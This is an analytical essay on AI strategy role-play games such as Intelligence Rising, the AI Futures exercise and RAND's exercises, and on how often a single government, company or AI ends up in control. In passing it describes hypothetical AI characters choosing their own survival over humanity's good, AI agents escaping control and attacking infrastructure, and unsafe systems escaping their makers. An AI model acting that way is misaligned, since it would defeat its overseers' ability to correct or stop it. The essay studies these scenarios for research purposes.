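# Who ended up in control in AI strategy games and tabletop exercises

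## How the games work and what counts as concentration of power

AI strategy games are role-play exercises in which people act out how governments and companies might behave as AI systems become very powerful. In a few hours, a small group plays through months or years of an imagined future, taking the roles of presidents, ministers, chief executives and occasionally an AI system. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began running such games in 2017, and think tanks, forecasters and a British charity now run them for officials, students and the staff of AI companies. Most organisers want to teach or explore possibilities, but the games also provide a record of what hundreds of people did when control of the world's most advanced technology seemed within reach.

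Nearly all of the games are tabletop exercises, guided role-plays in which people take the parts of decision-makers and talk through an unfolding scenario. Emergency services use the same term for informal meetings where a response team discusses who would do what, usually with a facilitator's help, according to the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises*. The games descend from these meetings and from wargames, which officers have used to practise strategy since the Prussians developed them in the late eighteenth century, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019).

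Much depends on the facilitator, who runs the game. If a player heading one company announces that her hackers will steal a rival's best model, someone has to decide whether the theft works, whether the rival notices, and what follows. Game designers call this adjudication. In a tabletop exercise, one facilitator can usually do it alone, sometimes with dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. Decision games take an hour or two, and the players' answers often feed a discussion without changing the story. Full-scale wargames can run for more than a week and take months to plan.

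The games most relevant to who ends up in control are Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise on its AI 2027 forecast, and RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. They differ considerably in who plays and how much the players can change.

### Intelligence Rising

In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried out a role-play about AI strategy. Three people took part, and it "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran free-form versions at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each.

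In these early games, players often chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to advocacy groups, and could attempt any action they thought of. A game had four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years. Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one action in ten would be something they thought the real actor had only a 10% chance of doing. In one Cambridge game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and press reports that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most intellectual work. Sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

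Endings like that are vivid but nearly impossible to compare, because the roles changed from game to game and the outcome depended on the facilitator's own view of the world. So in the late summer of 2019 a larger group met at the Future of Humanity Institute for a five-day design workshop and wrote the first structured version, called Intelligence Rising. A second workshop followed in February 2020. The game then moved online because of the pandemic, and in-person play resumed in 2022. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives outsiders a fair picture of the game, with people around a table scattered with cards and dice. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, founded in 2022, now looks after it.

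Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. All of them, including those played in person, followed the rules of the online version with small variations. Outside conferences, a game usually had 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three.

Intelligence Rising's slides for new players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list four teams, made up of two states (the United States and China) and two technology companies (Tencent and Google's parent company, Alphabet). A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour, and each round represents two years.

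A turn goes roughly like this. The facilitator describes the state of the world. The teams confer, then negotiate with each other, openly or in private. Each team then writes two "policy actions" in its own words, at least one of which must be public. A government might propose a treaty or threaten sanctions, and a company might lobby, buy a competitor or hack one. Each team also assigns all of its AI talent (its researchers, counted in points) to basic research or to products, and may keep that allocation secret. All four teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, tells teams privately about the results of their secret moves, and narrates the new state of the world, where the next turn starts.

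Two features of this sequence shape how players use power. With only two actions a turn, a government that uses both on a trade dispute has none left for AI regulation. Because everyone moves at the same time, a team that suspects a rival of running a secret project must either act on the suspicion or wait a turn, which is two years of game time.

Teams roll dice to determine whether research succeeds. In the first structured version, a team rolled one die for every point of talent on a project. In the later player slides, a 5 or a 6 on a six-sided die is a success. If these two rules are combined and one success is enough, a team with *n* points of talent on a project succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33% with one point, 70% with three and 87% with five. The card for a "General Language Model", one of the first technologies on offer, adds a point of talent, so a team that develops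 it early rolls more dice next time.

Teams do their research along a preset technology tree, in which each advance unlocks the ones after it. The 2019 tree had many branches, but the online version has only two lanes, one for systems that handle language and model the world, and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research at the fourth and last level leads to either AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, or Comprehensive AI Services, the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together do what a general one would. The designers class both as radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game, which they expect to change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did.

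Short of that, each level offers products and capabilities that add to a team's scores. There are four scores: hard power (military action), soft power (persuasion, legislation and a country or firm's ability to attract talented people), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and budget. A chatbot-like product adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Teams draw on the scores to carry out their policy actions, so a company that has sold well can afford moves that a poorer one can't. New technology also brings "concerns", harmful side effects that remain until someone uses an action to remove them.

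A team wins by keeping its score three points above the next highest for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. Everybody loses if global stability, a shared score, reaches zero, or if any team develops either system without sufficient safety measures.

That last condition puts one more roll at the end of the race. A team that reaches RTAI has to find out whether its system is safe, and when several teams get there on the last turn each of them rolls separately, as the facilitators explain in the preprint of their study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). By the letter of the player slides, one failure is enough to sink all four teams. If each of two finishers had a 70% chance of a safe system, both would be safe 49% of the time; with three finishers the figure drops to 34%. (These odds are only an illustration. The facilitator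 judges how safe a system is from what happened in the game.)

Much of the game still depends on judgement, despite the dice, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. Facilitators differed, for example, on how to resolve a state's attempt to nationalise a company and how to decide how safe an advanced system is, both of which bear on control. The facilitators compared notes between games and made small adjustments. In 2023 the team added a "policy tree" of ready-made governance measures, and the study excludes the games that used it.

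### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit group of forecasters whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. Its best-known publication, AI 2027, is a detailed story of how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027, mainly because AI systems take over the work of building better ones. The story has two endings, but the exercise allows for others.

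The game starts in April 2027 of the organisers' scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, a system that programs better than the best human engineers. China is close behind and has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can run its own copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the organisers chose that date because it is the last point in the scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". From then on they expect governments to consider extreme moves. A session takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people.

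Each player has a separate role. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with a dozen people, including the President of the United States, the President's Chief of Staff and one man who played the whole AI safety community. Other sessions have included roles for the leading AI companies, China and Europe. Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. Each round of his game lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, and the AI became more capable from one round to the next, including at training its own successors.

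Adler first rolled dice to find out what his AI character wanted. The organisers think that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system the values its makers intend, so the roll decides whether the AI shares human values. Adler's roll went badly. His character wasn't malicious, but it was to choose its own survival whenever that conflicted with the good of humanity.

This exercise covers a shorter period than Intelligence Rising, and more is decided before play begins. The race already has two leaders, and the theft has happened. Play determines how the people at the table respond over the following months and how the AI's player interprets their response.

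The AI Futures Project reports over 30 runs of its tabletop exercise, in an undated count, and says that "more than a dozen" of them, with hundreds of participants, informed AI 2027. The total across all groups is at least 30, because other people can run the exercise too. *AGI animals wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, a group concerned with what AI means for animals, played it once "as is" before rewriting it around animal welfare. The AI Futures Project has since published a second scenario, AI 2040, and is still developing exercises for decision-makers. Nobody seems to keep a full count, and most of the runs have no public written account.

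### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation with a long history of work on national security, runs exercises that simulate a single meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee. On this committee, the heads of the main American departments and agencies prepare advice for the President. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the format. RAND picks 10 to 16 participants for their careers and knowledge, and they meet for two hours without preparing beforehand. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

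In each of two turns, a subject expert briefs the group on a crisis and takes questions. The participants then work out what the crisis means for the country, review the options their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and agree on what to recommend to the President. Players represent the interests of their office, such as Secretary of Defense, but needn't imitate anyone who has held it. Dedicated notetakers write down what is said, and RAND turns the notes from several runs of the same scenario into an after-action report on what participants discussed and decided.

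Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times. It opens with a huge cyberattack that nobody can trace. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control launched the attack and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. RAND's researchers write both turns beforehand, so the players' first recommendation is unlikely to change the second briefing. The researchers want to learn what officials would ask, what tools they would want and which plans they would need, which requires the same crisis every time.

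RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" of such simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners, across all its scenarios. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a national cabinet.

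The format is limited as a way to study power because everyone in the room is on the same side. There is no Chinese team to compete with and no company chief executive who could refuse an order. The game also ends once the advice is ready, before the President acts on it. RAND's reports can still show how much power officials want their government to have over AI in an emergency.

### Five forms of concentration of power

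Power over AI becomes more concentrated when fewer people or organisations than before control the most advanced systems and what those systems make possible. Any change therefore depends on the starting point, which differs between games. Intelligence Rising starts with four teams competing, while the AI Futures exercise starts with one company in the lead and one foreign government holding a stolen copy of its system. If both end with the United States government in sole control, concentration has increased more in Intelligence Rising.

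The definition also covers several different events, including one team pulling far ahead, a government taking over companies, a single final winner, a person or faction taking over from inside, and the AI itself gaining control. Players' accounts often fail to distinguish these, using phrases like "the US won" for more than one of them. Several can happen in a row in one game, as when a company takes the lead, its government seizes it, and the merged project finishes first. Which of them are possible depends on the rules and on which roles are in the game.

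One team can pull far ahead only if a game has at least two rivals and some way to tell how far apart they are. Intelligence Rising has both, and its three-point victory rule comes close to defining what counts as far ahead. The rule also requires the lead to last a full turn, which gives the other teams one chance to combine against the leader, sabotage it or make a deal. Such a lead is therefore less than a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer stop the leader from getting its way. In the AI Futures exercise, players have to judge the gap from the facilitator's story. A RAND group has no rival teams, so a foreign lead can appear only in the briefing.

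A game can show a government takeover only if separate players represent the state and the company, because otherwise nobody is there to lose control. In the strict form, nationalisation, the state takes full control. Looser arrangements, such as a public-private partnership in which the company keeps some control over a joint project, concentrate power less, but are often hard to tell apart from nationalisation in a short summary. Intelligence Rising has two states and two companies, so it is well suited to showing the difference, though no written rule sets when a seizure succeeds, and the facilitator's ruling can decide the game. The AI Futures exercise can also show it when company leaders have seats alongside the President. In a RAND session, participants can only recommend a takeover, and no company is present to resist it.

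Takeovers also make it harder to count independent actors. A government and the companies on its side form a bloc, which may act as one team long before any formal takeover. If Alphabet's players clear every move with the American team, there are already fewer independent actors.

Whether a game ends with a single winner depends on its rules. In Intelligence Rising, a team wins by developing RTAI safely. Play normally stops there, so players rarely find out whether the winner would share the system, sell it or use it to rule the world. Two or three teams can also develop safe RTAI in the same turn, leaving no sole winner. Rules like these make some endings more likely than others, whatever the real odds are. A report that one team "won" is therefore evidence that it reached the most advanced AI first, but only weaker evidence that it would have controlled everything afterwards.

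Most games leave out takeovers from inside a government or company, which require at least two people there who want different things and can hide their moves from each other. The 2019 version of Intelligence Rising had the roles for this: each state had a president and a defence chief, each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab, and every character had its own sheet. The designers later wrote victory conditions for whole teams, so the rules give colleagues no reason to plot against each other, although nothing stops them. The AI Futures exercise leaves more room for inside takeovers because the President and the Chief of Staff are separate people with separate turns at persuasion. RAND's principals have rival departments to defend, but nobody plays the president, who holds the office most worth capturing.

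Last, the AI itself may end up in control. This stretches the definition, because an AI system is neither a person nor an organisation in the usual sense, but it still counts because everyone who had control loses it to a single holder. To show this move by move, a game needs a player for the AI, goals for that player which may conflict with everyone else's, and rules that let the AI grow stronger during the game. Of the three families, only the AI Futures exercise has all of these as standard. In Intelligence Rising, no team plays the AI. The game represents a system escaping its makers as a failed safety roll and a loss for all four teams, without describing how it escaped or what it did next. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the agents have already escaped when the group hears of them, and the script determines their behaviour.

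## How often one actor ended up in control

Games of Intelligence Rising often ended with several teams reaching the most advanced AI on the same turn, but some ended with one winner. The people who ran the games describe both endings but don't say how many games ended each way, and there seems to be no published count for any other AI strategy game.

### How the facilitators gathered their evidence

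The main source, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, relies largely on the memories of three people who helped design the game, facilitated it and co-wrote the study. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15 (some games had more than one facilitator). The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, facilitated none of the games and led the sessions in which the others pooled their recollections.

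The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing its early, middle, late and end stages and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by how strongly they had featured. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games (40%) and wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of them. At least about 15 games therefore have neither.

As a reminder, Saeri gave the facilitators the forms from their own games. Each then answered three questions alone in writing: what decision-makers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and behaviours had recurred, and how running the game had changed his own views. Together, the three sorted their answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard and agreed on a label for each group.

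Writing the lists separately was sensible because it kept one person's memory from influencing the others at the start. The second question was about things that recurred, so an ending that happened once in 43 games probably wouldn't make anyone's list. None of the questions was about who ended up in control. The study's appendix gives each game's date, facilitator, type of client, location and whether the client paid, but not how the game ended. This isn't very surprising, since the facilitators designed the game mainly for teaching.

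### Several winners on the last turn

The facilitators sorted the recurring events into twelve clusters, and labelled the one about final outcomes "Winners take all rather than winner takes all". They report that more than one team often develops RTAI on the last turn. Each team then makes its own safety roll, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. In their example, a breakthrough in basic research becomes public, and several technology companies put much of their talent into building RTAI at once.

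The facilitators call this a multipolar outcome, meaning that several centres of power remain. Some of the 43 games had teams for Microsoft or Baidu, and American companies typically sided with the American government. If Alphabet and Microsoft finish together, the technology may therefore still belong to one bloc, whereas two rival blocs have it if Alphabet and Tencent finish together. The cluster covers both cases, and the facilitators don't report how often each occurred. They mention games in which both blocs rolled for safety, so rivals shared at least some finishes.

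Even when rivals shared control at the end, they came from the handful of actors who were in the race from the beginning, and most of the world was left out. In the early free-form games, Avin and his colleagues tried adding teams with no advanced AI research of their own and no authority over those who had it. These teams had very few useful moves and tended not to affect the outcome much, which is one reason the later game has so few teams.

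### Why the rules make shared finishes likely

Once the research leading up to the last step on the technology tree is public, every team can attempt that step in the same turn. Facilitators sometimes make the research public themselves by announcing that somebody outside the game has made the discovery independently.

The two-year turns can also produce a tie between companies that would have finished eighteen months apart in a game with shorter turns. Play normally stops once somebody has RTAI, so a team that holds back may not get another turn to catch up. Players who understand this have good reason to put everything into the final step as soon as they see a rival doing so.

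The dice rule in the player slides shows roughly how strong the effect is. If three teams each put three points of talent into the last step, each has a 70% chance of finishing it that turn. The chance that at least two of them finish on that turn is then 79%, and the chance that exactly one does is 19%. With two teams, the chance of a shared finish falls to 50%. More companies at the table therefore make ties more likely, and Axios reports that the organisers can add another technology company for large groups.

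If each finished system has a 70% chance of passing its safety roll, a race between three teams has a 13% chance of producing a single safe winner, a 34% chance of producing several safe winners, and a 51% chance that at least one team builds an unsafe system. In the remaining 3% of cases, nobody finishes. If only one team has the necessary research and keeps it secret, its chance of being the single safe winner on that turn is 49%. These odds are illustrative, but they show that the same rules can produce a shared finish or a sole winner, depending on whether the last piece of research is public.

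Theft, like publication, spread AI capabilities between blocs. The facilitators found it surprisingly common, late in the game, for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with more cyber power could then steal the other's AI research, sometimes while the facilitator was resolving the last turn. Some of these thefts set off further attacks or hurried negotiations. In other games no team responded, and those were the games in which both blocs rolled for safety.

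So the shared finishes are partly a result of the game's design. Shorter turns, or companies keeping their research secret by default, would probably lead to fewer of them. The facilitators note that AI research has become much more secretive in recent years.

### Games with one winner

Some games clearly had a single winner, because the facilitators describe them. When China "won" the race, they write, the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. When both governments stayed out of AI development, American and other Western companies tended to get ahead of Chinese ones but often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. The facilitators also came to think that, where one system was going to dominate, an agreement protecting the independence of other states was critical to a good ending. Without such an agreement, whoever was behind had reason to attack,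 and often did.

These passages describe the conditions under which one side won, but they don't show that this was common or make clear how much the winner would have controlled. The facilitators write that a Chinese victory would spread Chinese values and an American victory would spread Western values, and players on the losing side plainly feared permanent domination. But these are only expectations about what would have happened after the game ended.

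Cyber power is often decisive late in the game, and a team or bloc can gain so large an advantage that the game ends before anyone has developed RTAI. This kind of victory comes closer than others to showing a single actor in control. The facilitators call it a decisive strategic advantage and say games did not often end this way.

The three-point victory rule partly explains why, because it gives rivals a turn to respond. A large cyber advantage can also be used to steal research, and the facilitators report that it more often decided games this way. Stealing the leader's work adds a competitor to the race for RTAI, which makes a shared finish more likely.

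It is probably no accident that the facilitators mention these early endings in connection with cyber power. Armies grow in public, whereas a team can build up its hacking ability through secret actions. Rivals who can't see an advantage growing have less opportunity to combine against it. (The facilitators make this comparison to explain why cyber build-ups were more destabilising. Its application to early endings is an inference.)

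### Resistance to a single company in control

Players often objected to the idea that a company could grow rich enough to "capture the future", the facilitators' phrase for gaining a lasting strategic advantage through wealth. The facilitators discuss this objection under the heading of common misconceptions, but they write that players may have been making a realistic judgement about how markets work, or may have found it hard to imagine something so far from present experience.

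They cite the East India Company, the English trading company that came to rule large parts of India in the eighteenth century, as a precedent. Its history shows that a firm can acquire the powers of a state. It's a weaker precedent for a company taking control of the whole future, because the East India Company held a monopoly granted by the British state, and Parliament increasingly controlled it from the 1770s on. A sceptical player could cite the same history to argue that governments eventually step in.

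This scepticism also affects the evidence. Players who think it absurd that a company could take over the world won't plan for it when they play the company, and they will dispute a facilitator's ruling that brings it about. If few games ended with a company in charge, part of the reason may be that players had ruled it out beforehand.

However, the objection concerned wealth, and a company can also win by building RTAI. In the games, American companies often grew to match or exceed their government's capacity for AI research, and in some partnerships with the state they kept the final decision on whether to deploy the system. Players seem to have accepted a company with that much power more readily when its power came from technology and a government backed it than when its power came from money alone.

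### What the facilitators' frequency words can support

The facilitators use phrases such as "often" and "in a few games" instead of counts. The table lists the phrases most directly related to power, with the number of games out of 43 that each could reasonably mean.

| What happened | The facilitators' words | Number of games |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | "almost always" | Unknown, because the number of games with fully public research is unknown |
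| States raced through companies, for instance by funding them | "most games" | At least 22 |
| States competed directly, often after taking over companies | "a large minority" | At most 21, and probably more than 10 |
| Several teams reached RTAI on the last turn | "often" | Unknown |
| The bloc in second place attacked the leader | "quite a few games" | Unknown, but more than a handful |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly | "the few games" | Small |
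| Somebody used nuclear weapons | "a few games" | Small, but not zero |
| A decisive advantage ended the game early | "not frequent" | Fewer than half, and probably far fewer |
| A team with RTAI delayed its use over immediate safety concerns | "no team" | Zero |

Only "most", "a large minority" and "no team" have a fairly clear numerical meaning. The facilitators give one fraction, saying that computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan in "around a third of the most recent games", but they don't say which games count as the most recent.

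How often one actor ended up in control depends on whether you count all 43 games or only those in which somebody reached RTAI. The two rates could be quite different because some games, such as those with early cyber victories, ended before anyone reached RTAI. Even if the number of shared finishes were available, subtracting it from 43 wouldn't give the number of sole winners, because the remainder would include games that nobody won.

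Adding up the rows doesn't work either, because the same game can count in several of them. For example, a government can take over a company, the second-place bloc can attack, and two teams can still finish together.

The words are also hard to read as rough proportions because no facilitator ran more than 20 of the games. "Quite a few" might mean four games to one facilitator and eight to another. The joint session produced wording all three could accept, but it didn't give them a shared set of cases to count.

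### Newer exercises

RAND has published reports on many more recent games, but their format doesn't produce endings in which one actor is or isn't in control, so they can't be counted here. RAND's report on loss of control across five scenarios draws on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. The scenarios include a cyber surprise and the politics of energy on the Korean Peninsula. RAND's report on its Societal Warfare games adds seven more, the last in April 2026. In these, officials face a Chinese campaign that exploits anger about AI taking jobs and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Both reports describe the problems players identified, and the capabilities and prepared plans they thought governments would need.

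The AI Futures Project is better placed to produce a count, because its games play out the struggle for control. Players such as Adler have published accounts of single sessions. These help show how a particular ending came about, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens, because people are more likely to write about a game that shook them than about an uneventful one. Dramatic endings, including AI takeovers, are therefore probably overrepresented.

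### What a small number of games can rule out

A small sample of recorded games can't show that players hardly ever bring about a certain ending, such as one company ruling the world, even if that ending never occurred in any of them.

If an ending has probability *p* in each game, and the games are independent of one another, the chance of not seeing it in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

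*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the 17 games with completed forms, this gives a bound of about 16%, so an ending that occurs in nearly one game in six could be missing from all 17 forms by chance. For all 43 games, the bound is about 7%.

43 is a reasonable number to use for games in which one company took over the world, because a facilitator would probably remember that ending even without a form. The 17 forms are a safer basis for details a facilitator might well forget, such as whether two or three companies finished together in a game from 2021. Even the forms may not be a fair sample, because facilitators chose whether to fill them in and may have been more diligent after interesting games.

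The only zero in the table is for teams that delayed deploying RTAI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the chance to delay in almost all games. If we take 43 as the number of opportunities, the calculation shows that the true rate of such delays could still be as high as 7% of games.

But the games were not independent, so the true bounds are higher. The same three people ran all of them, and each facilitator's views on how easily a hack succeeds or a government seizes a company will push his games towards similar endings. The facilitators also compared notes between games, so a ruling in one game could influence another facilitator's ruling later. Most groups came by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk, and many players would have arrived with the same ideas about how the story should go.

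Statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters. If each facilitator ran about *m* games, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes of one facilitator's games are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then *N* games contain roughly as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Dividing the 43 games equally among three facilitators gives an *m* of about 14. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 then reduces 43 games to the equivalent of about 18, and the upper bound for an ending never seen rises from 7% to 15%. At the extreme, where the facilitator's outlook settles everything, there are in effect only three observations and the bound is 63%.

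The real value of ρ is unknown. Estimating it would require knowing how each game ended and who ran it. The appendix names who ran each game, and the facilitators' forms describe the end stage of 17 games, so the facilitators could start a proper count from records they already have.

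## Governments taking control of AI companies

In Intelligence Rising, companies do most of the AI research, so a government that wants to race another government directly often has to bring a company under its control first. Chinese teams did this easily, and often acted as if they already controlled the companies. American teams found it harder, tried it later, and usually settled for a partnership in which the company kept much of the power.

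### China and its company

The rules treat the Chinese government and Tencent (Baidu in some games) as separate teams, each with its own scores and two actions a turn. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the players on these teams spent most of their turns together around one table and planned their actions jointly, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't told them to cooperate. Chinese companies also acted without their government's knowledge much less often than American companies did.

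The facilitators therefore describe the nationalisation of Chinese companies as "implicit to some degree throughout the game". A formal takeover, if one happened at all, tended to come late. It changed less than might be expected because the two teams were already acting as one.

One successful takeover can still give a team a winning lead in a close game, because a team wins by staying three points ahead for a full turn. In the facilitators' example, China nationalises Baidu, which adds to China's cyber power and gives it a decisive cyber advantage.

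State involvement also made up for Chinese companies having less AI talent than American ones. The race could be closer when the Chinese government was heavily involved and the American government wasn't.

The facilitators explain the Chinese players' ready cooperation by pointing to real Chinese politics, where the state interferes in private firms more often and firms represent its interests. But most players came from Europe and North America, and many were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. The facilitators doubt that players' confidence in a role is a good guide to how accurately they play it. The lack of conflict within the Chinese bloc may partly reflect how Western players imagine China, and the games offer no way to tell that apart from a realistic judgement.

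### Why American takeovers came late and often failed

American government teams usually spent the early turns trying to persuade the companies to join forces with them or agree on a common strategy. By the middle of the game there was often some joint organisation, such as an industry body for AI safety or a partnership to develop new capabilities. Attempts at a complete takeover typically came only near the end.

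An American team that announced a takeover then had to pass an extra test. Facilitators sometimes required an "internal stability" check, which represented opposition in Congress. At other times they required an opposed soft power check, which represented a legal challenge by the company, so the company's soft power counted against the government's. The facilitators mention no such test for China.

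A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a facilitator gives an order to nationalise a company a 70% chance of success, and gives each extra check a 50% chance. An American government that faces one check then succeeds 35% of the time, and one that faces both succeeds about 18% of the time. If it faces one check and has time for two attempts on successive turns, its chance of succeeding at least once is 58%, still below the 70% that China has with a single attempt. The second attempt also uses up another of the government's scarce actions and another two years of game time. (All of these odds are illustrative.)

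The longer a government waits, the harder the legal check is to pass, because companies gain soft power and money as the game goes on. The facilitators think this is how American firms escaped the most drastic measures. Government teams tended to react to problems after they appeared, and some of their players were still working on misinformation, data governance or autonomous weapons when companies were already pursuing RTAI. American teams also lost time to elections. As a result, a company was often at its strongest by the time an American government saw a reason to take it over.

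The facilitators report that very few partnerships involved the Defense Production Act, another sign that American teams rarely used the force of law against companies. The Act, passed in 1950, gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. The facilitators write that it effectively lets federal agencies nationalise firms or take control of their operations when national security depends on them. This is a broad reading, since the Act's best-known power today is to make companies fill government orders ahead of other customers' orders, and its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. If a player used the Act to seize an AI company, the facilitator would have good reason to call for a check on how the courts would respond.

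The facilitators allow for this doubt elsewhere in the study, writing that nationalisation in the United States may need either the Act or new legislation.

### What each side kept in an American partnership

American companies could grow to rival their government in research capacity and available cash, so the government had to offer them something in return for cooperation, such as favourable regulation.

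The American government often wanted autonomous weapons and needed the companies' researchers to build them. In quite a few games, the companies agreed in exchange for government resources, often doing the research in secret. In others, the players acting as the company argued among themselves and refused.

Partnerships to build RTAI divided power in a similar way. The companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the system, while the state kept control of its armed forces and could use them to defend the project.

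The difference matters most on the last turn. A partnership may then have a finished system whose safety is uncertain, with China close behind. If the company's players decide to deploy it, the outcome for the whole world depends on their dice roll. If they want to wait, the government can only try to persuade them or use force, and turning its army on its own AI project would probably damage what it wants to control. The government would have a veto if both sides had to agree to deployment, but it has none in the arrangement that the facilitators describe as common.

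Some deals were less favourable to the companies. The facilitators' examples of late-game moves include the United States taking a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. A majority owner can normally appoint a business's managers, so this is much closer to a takeover than a joint research programme is, even though Microsoft would keep a minority stake in the division and all of its other businesses. The details of partnerships varied from game to game, so the word "partnership" alone isn't enough to tell who could order a deployment.

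American companies supported their government in public but were much more likely than Chinese companies to act behind its back. A partnership could therefore look united from outside while the company and the government worked towards different goals.

### Three meanings of "nationalisation"

How often governments took over companies depends heavily on what counts as a takeover, and the facilitators use "nationalisation" in more than one sense. A footnote in the text about races between states extends it to public-private partnerships as well as complete takeovers. In the list of recurring events, "complete nationalisation" explicitly excludes partnerships. Elsewhere the facilitators apply the word to the close cooperation between the Chinese state and its companies, which needs no formal takeover.

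| The facilitators' claim | What "nationalisation" covers there |
|---|---|
| States competed directly in "a large minority" of games, which "often" required efforts at nationalisation | Complete takeovers and partnerships |
| Governments "often" tried to nationalise companies or form partnerships towards the end | Takeovers, with partnerships named separately |
| Complete nationalisation was acceptable in China but not in the West | Complete takeovers only |
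| Nationalisation of Chinese companies was "implicit" throughout the game | Close cooperation without a formal takeover |

The first claim is the most likely to mislead, because it describes how often states raced each other directly and doesn't give the number of takeovers. Suppose that 18 games had such a race and 12 of those involved an effort at nationalisation. The 12 would include partnerships in which an American company kept its owners and its control over deployment, and could include failed attempts. Anywhere from 0 to 12 of those games could then have had a completed takeover, and the number in which the United States took full control of a company would probably be near the bottom of that range.

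The facilitators distinguish direct races between states from races through companies. They say that in most games states raced through companies, for instance by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. But in the footnote they count partnerships as nationalisation, which belongs to the direct races, so an American partnership with Alphabet could put a game in either group.

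The number of games in which a state controlled an AI company rises sharply if we count informal control in China, where the government and its company routinely acted together. The share could therefore be very small or very large depending on the definition of control, even if everyone agreed about what the players did.

The journal version of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* didn't resolve this. It keeps the preprint's sentence about "a large minority" and its footnote unchanged. According to the preprint's executive summary, which the journal version lacks, "true nationalisation" is easier in China and partnerships are easier in the United States. The summary is clearer on this point than either main text. The journal version describes the Chinese form of nationalisation as "more akin to complete privatisation", which is almost certainly a slip for complete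 nationalisation, since the passage contrasts full state control with American partnerships.

The word "nationalization" can be unclear outside the games too. It "can obscure as much as it clarifies", according to The Cairo Review's article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which opens with the early 2026 clash between the United States Department of War and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of AI.

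### The case for putting one state in charge

The facilitators think coordination is the hardest part of developing RTAI, and they argue that nationalisation solves it best, especially when international agreements support it.

Companies racing each other have little reason to assign scarce researchers to safety, because a competitor who skips that work will finish first. Each would prefer that someone else do it. In the games, companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the last moment. A single national owner ends the race at home and can move researchers to safety work without a domestic rival pulling ahead. Chinese teams fairly often moved researchers to safety, either by assigning their own or by having Tencent do so. The facilitators found that China was generally more successful at coordinating its own side, which they attribute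 largely to the ease of nationalising its companies.

Fewer projects also make an international deal simpler. Four independent developers form six pairs, any of which can fall out or suspect each other of cheating, while two national projects form only one. Having fewer projects also reduces the risk at the final safety roll, since every extra system is another chance of disaster. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, four separate systems are all safe only 24% of the time.

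The odds are best when only one project is left, but the main objection is that whoever controls that project then has no rival able to restrain them. Nationalisation reduces the danger from competition by giving one state the power that several actors held before. A private company that can refuse an order makes it harder for a government to coordinate, but it is also one of the few actors in the game able to stop that government from misusing the technology.

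The facilitators write that nationalisation offers the best chance of achieving "the win conditions". Play normally ends once a team meets those conditions, so a state that would go on to dominate everyone else counts as just as successful as one that would share the benefits.

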